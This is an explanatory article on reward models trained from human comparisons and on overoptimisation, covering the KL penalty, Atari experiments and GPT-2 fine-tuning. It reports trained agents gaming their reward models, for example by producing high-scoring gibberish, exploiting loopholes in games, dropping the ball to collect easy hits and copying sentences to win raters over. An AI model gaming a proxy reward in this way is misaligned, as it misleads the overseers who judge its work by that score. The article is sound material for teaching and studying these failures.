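# Reward models trained on human feedback, and what happens when they are optimised without it

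## How a reward model is trained from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People compare two or more outputs and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then train a neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each output a score. They train a second network, the policy, by trial and error to produce outputs that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Developers of language models later adopted it, and ChatGPT made it widely known.

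Using a reward model saves a great deal of human time because the policy can keep training against it without anyone looking at the outputs. This lack of human checking also allows the method's characteristic failure. The score tends to keep rising, but whether the outputs keep improving depends on how accurately the reward model scores outputs unlike the ones people compared.

### What pretraining leaves undone

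A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, and drawing one token at a time from the model's probabilities produces new text. Developers first train the network to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can already write fluent prose.

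Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. For example, an exam question on a web page is usually followed by another exam question, so a model that predicts the most likely continuation may respond to a question with another question instead of answering it.

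Supervised fine-tuning partly fixes this by training the model to imitate good answers written by people. RLHF on language models usually starts from a model trained this way. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with imitation. The training loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing the wrong one of two synonyms. The model also has to give probability to every human example, including the careless ones. And quality can drop further when the model generates text from its own earlier words instead of a person's.

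### Why nobody writes the reward as a formula

Training the model directly on quality would be preferable, and reinforcement learning does this when a program can compute the reward, such as the score in a video game. For most things people want, no such program exists. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task will often reward behaviour that satisfies the function without producing a decent scrambled egg.

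The same difficulty arises with summaries. Researchers have long scored them with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one model purely to raise ROUGE, then asked people to rate its summaries of 100 news articles, with five raters per summary. That model had the highest scores on two versions of ROUGE and the least readable summaries in the experiment. Stiennon and colleagues later found that ROUGE scores matched their raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their improved models.

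According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF exists because nobody can write a loss function for what people want from a model's answers, so their recorded preferences are used instead. People can judge a summary without being able to specify beforehand what it should be like, and often without being able to write one as good themselves.

A reward model is used in place of human raters mostly because paying people to judge every output would be too expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy produced two million outputs in a training run, and each one needed a reward. Human raters made 5,000 judgements for the simpler tasks and 60,000 for the harder ones, and a reward model trained on those judgements supplied the rewards.

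### Comparing instead of scoring

Early on, Ziegler and colleagues tried asking raters to score each output on an absolute scale, and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Christiano and colleagues found the same with short video clips of simulated robots.

One problem with ratings is that raters use the same scale differently. In the aesthetic judgements collected for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one rater's average mark on a five-point scale was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of marks at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. Comparisons remove much of this variation, since a harsh rater and a generous one can both prefer the same picture. Raters agreed modestly more with the group's ranking when they compared pairs (rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated items singly (0.71 to 0.87).

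A comparison does not measure the absolute quality of either answer. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer may be the less bad of two wrong ones.

Comparisons are noisy, too. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and picked the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response "much" better, and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better. The sample is small, but the results fit the intuition that people choose almost at random when two responses seem about equally good.

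Some of the error is also systematic. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that raters may judge hard material by its writing style if they cannot read the code or if they miss the one false statement in a long answer. Collecting more labels will average out random disagreement but not a shared taste for confident prose, and a reward model that predicts its raters well will reproduce that taste.

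### From comparisons to a score

If a careful rater picks A over B only some of the time, it makes sense to model the choice as a probability. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard way of doing so in 1952. Each item has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 differ by 1 and give a 73% chance that the rater prefers the first. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

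To build the reward model, engineers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number. They then adjust the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring output and 1.31 if the rater chose the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best reproduce the pattern of choices. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability never goes above 95% or below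 5%, however far apart the scores are.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Engineers therefore fix the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

Scoring each output with a single number also puts all the outputs in a single order. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists such cycles as a known weakness of the approach, along with preferences that change during labelling or with the framing of the question.

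The comparisons constrain the reward model's scores only for outputs that raters saw and for others similar enough for the network to generalise correctly. The network still scores any other output, but no human judgement supports that score. This is the most important limit when the reward model is later optimised.

### Training the policy, with a penalty for drift

The policy starts as a copy of an existing language model, and engineers keep a second, frozen copy as the reference model. In each round, the policy produces an output for a prompt, the reward model scores the output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Most early work used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm.

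Left at that, the policy will go wherever the scores are highest, and in the 2019 experiments with GPT-2 it went to gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy on the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives to that output, ρ(y|x) is the probability the reference model gives to it, and β is a positive number that sets the penalty's strength. If training has made an output 100 times more likely than it was under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6, so with β = 0.5 the penalty lowers the reward for that output by 2.3 points.

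Averaged over everything the policy produces, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the policy from the reference model:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)], summed over all outputs y.

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. People call it a distance, but only loosely, since swapping the two models changes its value. Lambert explains that the divergence from the policy to the reference model becomes large when the policy puts a lot of probability on text to which the reference model gives very low probability. He describes the penalty based on this divergence as the most popular control on RLHF training as of 2026.

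Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps it near the outputs on which the reward model was trained. In Ziegler and colleagues' stylistic tasks, raters judged only whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

There is an exact answer to the question of which policy maximises the penalised reward:

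π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The derivation is short. Maximising the average of r − β log(π/ρ) is the same as minimising the average of log(π/ρ) − r/β. Substituting the definition of π* turns this second average into KL(π, π*) − log Z(x). The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two arguments are equal. So the best policy is π* itself.

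The ideal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward. Each extra point of reward multiplies an output's weight by about 1.6 when β = 2, and by about 7.4 when β = 0.5. A small β means a weak penalty, so the policy strongly favours high-scoring outputs.

### Three outputs, worked through

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in only three ways. Under the reference model, a dull answer has probability 0.8999, a good answer 0.1, and a string of gibberish 0.0001. Their true rewards, the scores people would give if asked, are 0, 1 and −5. Raters have compared the dull answer with the good one, so the reward model scores both correctly. No rater has seen the gibberish, and the reward model happens to give it 6. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward.

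Putting these numbers into the formula for the best policy gives the following.

| Policy | Probability of good answer | Probability of gibberish | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.145 | 0.02 |
| β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.91 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 8.1 |
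| β = 0.5, after raters label the gibberish | 0.45 | almost 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

With a strong penalty (β = 2), training makes the good answer more common while gibberish stays rare, and people would be a little happier with the result. The average true reward peaks at about 0.15 near β = 1.5 and falls as β decreases further. At β = 1, the good answer has more than twice its original probability, but the policy is already worse than the model it started from because one output in thirty is gibberish. At β = 0.5, the reweighting multiplies the gibberish's tiny probability by exp(12), roughly 163,000, and most outputs are gibberish.

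Someone who watched only the proxy reward would see 0.10, 0.17, 0.42 and 5.5, and would conclude that the last run was a triumph.

In the last row, raters have seen the gibberish and the reward model gives it −5. The penalty is as weak as before, but the average true reward is now 0.45, about three times the best that any β could achieve with the faulty scores. With those scores, the penalty could only limit the damage, and it also held back the good answer because it applies to every departure from the reference model, including improvements. Once the new label corrected the error, a weak penalty was an advantage because it held back the good answer less.

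The example makes the remedy look easier than it is, because there is only one bad output to correct. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write passages of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10^112 different passages. Some will have scores that are far too high, and after raters have corrected one kind, further training may well produce another. The example also assumes that training reaches the best policy for a given β. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate that optimum in a task with a known reward. They found that their policy was still well short of it after two million outputs, and that longer training closed most of the gap. Stopping early therefore also restrains the policy, so a run that looks safe at one length may not be safe at ten times that length.

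Economists and social scientists noticed this pattern long before anyone trained a reward model. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) traces the modern wording to Hoskin in 1996 and the main ideas to Campbell in 1969 and Goodhart in 1975. Overoptimisation is an extreme case of this pattern. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the range in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. In the three-output example, that range is every β below about 1.5. Real policies can enter it too. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised a summarising policy increasingly hard against one reward model, raters' preference for its summaries rose and then fell.

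The mechanism behind it is distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the reward model learns from samples of the original model but then has to score samples from the policy, which resemble the original samples less as the policy changes. Most distribution shift in machine learning is accidental, but in RLHF the training itself causes it by pushing the policy towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The policy therefore learns to avoid outputs that the reward model scores too low, which does little harm, and to produce those it scores too high.

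### Where people come in

Human judgement can enter this procedure before the policy trains against the reward model, while it trains, or after it has finished.

Before training, people write example answers and compare outputs from the existing model. If they give no further feedback, the collection is offline. The reward model then stays fixed, and the result depends on how well it generalises to outputs its raters never saw. This is the case in every row of the three-output example except the last.

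During training, people can label the policy's current outputs, and engineers can retrain the reward model on those labels. Only this corrects the reward model's scores for the kinds of output the policy has started to produce. Collection is online if labels arrive continuously, and batched if raters label a large set between training runs. (Stiennon and colleagues call their batched method "offline", which can confuse readers of the earlier papers.) Lambert reports that practitioners generally assume comparisons help most when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, though he adds that the need for such data is not well documented.

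After training, people can check the finished model. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes 800 comparisons against a competing model, with about 65 raters in each evaluation. The win rate counts a tie as half a win. This kind of check can catch a policy that has gone wrong while its proxy reward was rising. It doesn't change the reward model or the policy, so someone still has to discard the model, go back to an earlier version or collect new labels.

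Ziegler and colleagues hired the same company's raters to train and evaluate their models, a practice they called "perilous". A good result shows that the policy has learned to please those raters. If the raters overlook invented facts or favour a certain style, training rewards the policy for exploiting that, and the evaluation counts the exploit as quality. The paper includes samples of the models' output so that readers can judge for themselves.

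## Atari games, 2017: feedback given only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. They hid each task's built-in reward, such as the game score, from the agent (the policy acting in the game or simulation) and used it only to measure the agent's performance. They also blacked out the score on the screen and withheld the signal that a life had ended, since either could have revealed the goal.

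Games are a convenient place to look for overoptimisation because the score stands in for the true reward and is available at every moment of play. The agents started from random behaviour, so there was no competent reference model to keep them close to. If the reward model went wrong, new labels were the main way to correct it.

### Three processes at once

The method runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent plays and trains on rewards from the current reward model. In the second, a rater watches pairs of clips from the agent's play, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The rater can also call a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. The third process refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far, and the agent continues training with the updated version.

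The raters were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The Atari instructions were to play the game for five minutes, then choose the clip in which better things happen. Raters were to judge only what the clip showed, so an agent got no credit for having more lives left.

The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network was trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, and the average of their normalised outputs served as the reward. The ensemble also helped choose the queries. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the raters would see and kept those for which predictions varied most across the networks, on the assumption that a label is most useful where the reward model is least certain. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking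 pairs at random.

On Atari, the first 500 comparisons were of an untrained agent's behaviour. After that the rate of labelling fell steadily, to about half its initial level after 5 million frames and about a tenth after 45 million. The researchers wanted a decent reward model early, but they also wanted to keep some labels for behaviour the agent had not yet learned. For the same reason, the Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, which kept a large stock of old labels from outweighing the new ones.

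### What the labels cost

Raters took three to five seconds per query on average. The robotics experiments used 700 human comparisons per task and the Atari experiments used 5,500 per game, so rating took between about 30 minutes and five hours. Each pair of Atari clips covers 50 timesteps, so 5,500 pairs cover 275,000, about half a percent of a run of 50 million. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that cutting the number of labels much further would bring little benefit.

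Agents trained on human feedback nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks, but the Atari results were more mixed. With labels from people, the agent never learned to clear the first level of Qbert, but in the racing game Enduro it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score. The method also worked for tasks that had no score. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time while the agent built up some 70 hours of experience. The post says OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

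### Every label at the beginning

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, a procedure called ablation, to see which ones mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons offline, at the beginning of training, and the agents did poorly.

Pong shows most clearly what went wrong. A player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses a point when it gets past their own. When it had labels only from early in training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

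Christiano and colleagues blame distribution shift, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. They do not say which part was missing in Pong, but it was probably the reward for winning points. An untrained player misses most balls and hardly ever wins a point. Most of the informative comparisons would therefore be between a clip in which the agent loses a point and one in which little happens, and a reward model that had learned only "don't miss the ball" would predict nearly all of them correctly.

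Suppose the reward model correctly gives −1 for a lost point but gives 0 for a won point, where the true reward is +1. An agent that attacks and wins 80% of its points has an average true reward of 0.6 per point and an average predicted reward of −0.2. An agent that keeps the ball in play forever has an average of 0 for both. Training against the reward model will therefore turn a winning player into one that never finishes a point, even though the reward model scores lost points correctly.

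Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), the DeepMind members of the team, write in *Learning through human feedback* that the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations it has no labels for. This would mean that the model scored rallying too highly, whereas the team's paper stresses that it failed to reward winning points. Both could be true, since an untrained agent produces neither long rallies nor many won points, and the trained agent would behave the same way in either case.

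The evidence is fairly thin. Each Atari curve in the ablations averages about three runs and each robotics curve five, and the Pong failure happened only "sometimes". More importantly, no person labelled anything in these ablations. A program compared the clips by looking up their true reward, producing what researchers call synthetic labels. Careless or inconsistent raters therefore cannot have caused the failure, but the experiment shows only that labels have to be fresh and leaves open whether they have to be human. Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback must be "intertwined" with the agent's training, but applying the result to human feedback relies on an analogy with the program's labels.

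A few results from the runs with real raters hint that timing matters there too. On Atari, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be because contractors made mistakes and disagreed with each other, or because they worked at uneven rates, so that too many labels covered a narrow stretch of the agent's behaviour. They also blame the irregular progress of one simulated robot on a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule, though this was a single run.

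### New agents against frozen reward models

The reward model in the Pong ablation was at a disadvantage because all its labels came from the start of training. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used nine games to test whether a reward model trained alongside an agent until the agent played well could safely be left without further feedback.

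The agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then trained against a reward model for 50 million steps. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start and the rest spread over the run. For each game, the researchers took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch, so the new agent had a finished reward model from its first step.

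Agents trained with feedback given only at the start did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continued labelling. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, as the agents learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model.

The timing of the reward is one source of loopholes. A comparison constrains the total reward of a 25-step clip but gives little information about which step earned it. When Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned against true reward, the two generally agreed better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and they say that the weaker agreement over short spans makes the reward model exploitable in some games. For example, if the predicted reward for picking up a key arrives just before the agent touches it, the agent could repeatedly step towards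 the key and back, collecting predicted reward without picking it up.

Rare rewards make the problem worse. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, many pairs of clips contain no reward, so their labels are ties, which carry less information. Pong, however, was not among the three games in which the frozen model failed badly. That fits the guess about missing points, since this time the labels covered a run in which the agent had become good at scoring.

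Continued labelling did not stop agents from finding loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues saw the score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. They found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. With continued labelling, an exploit that becomes common in the agent's play also starts to appear in the clips, where labellers can mark it down.

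The corrections could come with some delay. The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, and when people supplied the labels, they did so about every six hours, or once every twelve rounds. Ibarz and colleagues call this online feedback, though the labels came in frequent small batches. Even so, someone has to be available throughout the run. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggests that the agent should ideally help decide when feedback is needed, for instance by estimating its own uncertainty, because timely feedback could otherwise be prohibitively expensive.

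### Labels that suit one agent and not the next

Ibarz and colleagues discussed the frozen models only briefly in their paper. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) later studied what makes a reward model that worked well for one agent fail to train another. They used simpler settings and, again, synthetic labels.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot called HalfCheetah learned to run. The researchers varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward model. Longer training improved the first agent's performance but worsened that of the new agents.

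The researchers hypothesise that too few of the labels covered bad or middling behaviour. An agent that trains for longer between rounds soon runs well, so most of its clips show good running and few show the awkward stages before it. A new agent starts with those stages, where the reward model has had few examples to learn from. The Pong ablation had the opposite problem, because its labels came from the start of training. The effect did not appear in the researchers' small grid-like environments, so it may depend on the task.

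The result also suggests that a label's freshness depends on the agent being trained. Each batch in the HalfCheetah runs was fresh for the agent that produced it, but the same labels may be no more useful than old ones to a new agent that behaves differently.

Averaging several reward networks can remove some of the danger. In another of McKinney and colleagues' environments, a doorway connects two rooms and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The first agent usually stays there, so the outer room gets few labels, and a single network sometimes gives parts of it a very high score. With one network, some new agents beat the first agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first, because the networks rarely make the same large error in the same place. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network,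 so their frozen models lacked this protection. McKinney and colleagues caution that a fix that works at this scale may not work on harder tasks.

If the remedy is to label the current agent's behaviour, it helps to focus those labels on its mistakes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward and use comparisons only to correct it. In each round they train an agent on the current reward, compare its behaviour with a separate reference policy's, and fit a correction. Where the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly, their loss favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising that of the better one. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, their method needed substantially fewer comparisons to produce good agents than learning a reward from scratch. The labels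 were synthetic here as well.

### What changed when people did the labelling

Ibarz and colleagues write that their results suggest a human in the training loop is effective against reward hacking in Atari. However, their frozen reward models were trained on synthetic labels, and the results were less encouraging in the runs where people did the labelling.

Human labels worked as well as synthetic ones in most games and better in Beamrider, but they were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Simple labelling mistakes explain only part of this gap. The raters mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, and when the researchers added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance fell substantially only in Montezuma's Revenge.

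The larger problem was that people rewarded what looked like good play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the game score does not penalise dying, but the rater marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Their labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour.

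Christiano and colleagues (2017) think their Enduro agent did so well because raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, which helps a beginner that cannot yet pass one. Rewarding intermediate steps backfired in Pong and Breakout. The raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball on purpose and collect an easy hit when play restarted. The agent was learning the wrong objective even though raters kept supplying labels throughout training.

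## GPT-2, 2019: gibberish, copied summaries and an overnight bug

In the Atari experiments, researchers could check the hidden game score to see when an agent had learned the wrong thing. Text has no such score, so anyone who trains a language model on human comparisons has to judge the result by reading it or by asking raters again. The raters may like outputs that the researchers think are poor, as happened to Ziegler and colleagues in 2019 when they applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time.

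### Four tasks and a reward model that kept changing

The researchers gave four tasks to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). In the two style tasks, the model continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens, and raters chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. In the other two tasks, the model wrote summaries of up to 75 tokens, either of CNN and Daily Mail news articles or of Reddit posts. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label users put on short summaries of their own posts.

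The raters were freelancers who worked through the labelling company Scale AI. For each prompt they saw four outputs and picked the best one. Reading the prompt takes time, and a choice among four gives more information for that time than a choice between two. The loss extends the one for pairs. The predicted chance that a rater picks output b is exp(r(b)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four outputs, where r is the reward model's score, so four equal scores give each output 25%.

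The reward model and the policy both started as copies of GPT-2, but the researchers trained them as separate networks. They had tried to use one network for both, partly hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. This never worked, because there were at most 60,000 labels to train the reward model and two million outputs to train the policy.

In the offline runs, raters labelled only the original GPT-2's outputs. In the online runs, they also labelled the policy's outputs during training, with three-quarters of these labels supplied by the halfway point. Training paused if raters fell behind schedule. The researchers trained the reward model once before the policy's first update and retrained it 19 times during the run, or roughly once every 100,000 outputs. Each time, they started again from GPT-2 and used every label collected so far, whereas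 older labels had been discarded when training the Atari reward model.

### Gibberish with a near-perfect score

Before relying on raters, Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on a reward that a program could compute. They trained a small network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its score as the reward for continuing the book excerpts.

Without a KL penalty, the policy produced the same string of words whatever the prompt. The paper prints continuations of three unrelated excerpts, and all contain "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The average score was about 8. The score is the classifier's log odds that a text is positive, so 8 corresponds to a probability of 99.97%.

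The classifier had learned from human-written reviews, and nobody writes reviews like this, so its training did not ensure that it would score such a string correctly.

The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its outputs unpredictable. The words varied a little more from one continuation to the next, but the text was still gibberish. The KL penalty also encourages variety, but it keeps the policy close to the reference model as well, and this result indicates that the second effect was needed to keep the text readable.

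This run optimised the policy against a sentiment classifier that was trained without human comparisons. It shows how badly a learned score can go wrong when nothing constrains the policy, but not how quickly a reward model trained on comparisons would fail in the same way. The failure also didn't depend on a shortage of labels, since the policy had direct access to the reward it was meant to maximise.

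With the penalty in place, a policy trained on the classifier produced readable text, but the classifier was still a poor substitute for human comparisons. In one excerpt, a woman called Ailia stands up to face a man called Gunnar. The classifier-trained policy continued with "I love this. I love this whole room", which reads more like a hotel review than a novel. A policy trained on human comparisons had Gunnar smile at her. Raters preferred the policy trained on human comparisons in 77% of cases.

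### Fresh labels helped with summaries but not with style

On the two style tasks, offline labels worked about as well as online ones. Raters compared a policy trained on 5,000 offline labels with one trained on 5,000 online labels. They split 50–50 on sentiment and favoured the online policy 52–48 on descriptiveness. Quadrupling the number of offline labels made about as little difference. Raters preferred the 5,000-label offline policy to the original GPT-2 88% of the time on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness.

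Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data. Earlier work had shown that a language model can learn to classify sentiment from a few labelled examples, so a reward model built on GPT-2 had probably learned most of what it needed before any rater was involved. The penalty also helped by limiting how far the policy's outputs could move from the ones raters had labelled. The researchers adjusted β during training to hold the policy about 10 nats from the reference model on sentiment and 6 on descriptiveness.

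Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how engineers reimplemented this part of the work and got learning curves on the style tasks that closely match those of OpenAI's released code. They used similar datasets where the original data had been lost or corrupted. In an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and the results got worse when the engineers left out the step that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities.

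For summaries, raters preferred the policy trained with online labels. Ziegler and colleagues report in their introduction that raters chose it 71% of the time on TL;DR, but their results table lists 64% on TL;DR and 65% on the news articles, with 60,000 labels for each policy. The table's figures are safer to use because the method behind them is clear. Three raters compared the two summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided.

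With that many texts, the random choice of articles would move the result by only a point or two. Random variation between training runs could matter much more. On TL;DR, the policy trained on 60,000 online labels lost 40–60 to one trained on 30,000, and on the news articles it lost 47–53 to one trained on 15,000. Extra labels seem unlikely to do harm, so two runs of the same method can probably differ by this much. An advantage of 64–36 is not much larger than the 60–40 result on TL;DR.

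On the news articles, the online policy had an average ROUGE score of 28.7 and the offline policy 25.6, while on TL;DR they were almost level at 11.2 and 11.1. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the news gap may be "largely noise", because training runs vary considerably and repeating them with human raters is expensive.

Still, the online policy did better on both datasets, and when the researchers read the offline policy's summaries, they found that many were inaccurate. The result also agrees with the Pong ablation, in which labels from early in training left the agent with an incomplete reward. Fresh labels probably helped the summariser, but these runs don't show by how much.

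### A summariser that copied

The online policy had learned to copy, although its network had no built-in copying mechanism. On TL;DR, 71% of the sentences in its summaries came word for word from the post, and on the news articles 98% did. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post about the paper, compares these rates with those of other versions of the model. The table below combines its figures with the researchers' own check of 30 summaries per dataset, in which they counted a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

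| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | – | – |

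A sentence copied from an article is usually still true in the summary, but the models that wrote their own sentences often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into a false one. Models that started from supervised fine-tuning got the best ROUGE scores and copied much less, but more than half of their summaries of Reddit posts contained something the post did not support.

The policy was somewhat selective about what it copied. It started its summary with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles, but almost never when a post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello", or an article with a label and a colon. The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so training with the reward model may have added only the tendency to copy.

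Raters preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Lead-3, a rule that takes the first three sentences of the text and needs no training, did better still, beating the human-written summaries 97% and 89% of the time. It also beat the trained policy, by 55–45 on Reddit posts and 60–40 on news articles, even though the policy had been trained with 60,000 human judgements and two million practice summaries per dataset.

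### What the raters were checking

The instructions to raters partly explain the copying. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to mark a summary down if it contained information not in the text, but did not ask them to mark it down for copying. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences, and these were accurate. Raters picked them, so the reward model learned to score them highly and the policy produced more of them.

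That explains why the policy beat models that made things up, but not why it beat human-written summaries, which are mostly accurate too. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the raters here and thought the human summaries captured the overall message better. According to the post, the raters favoured copying because they wanted to work quickly. To check a paraphrase, a rater has to read the article and compare its meaning with the summary's, whereas a copied sentence is easy to recognise. A rater in a hurry could pick whichever summary copied and usually avoid an obvious mistake.

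The agreement figures partly fit this account. The researchers measured how often two people picked the same one of four outputs, which would happen 25% of the time if they picked at random. On TL;DR, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two raters 46%, and a researcher and a rater 38%. (The paper's main text gives 46% for a researcher and a rater, but the full breakdown in its appendix gives that figure for two raters.) Raters therefore agreed with each other more than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut. On the sentiment task, where copying did not help, two raters agreed 38% of the time and a researcher and a rater 44%. However, the margins of error are as large as five points, and the test used outputs from the original GPT-2, so the figures do not measure how raters treated the copying policy.

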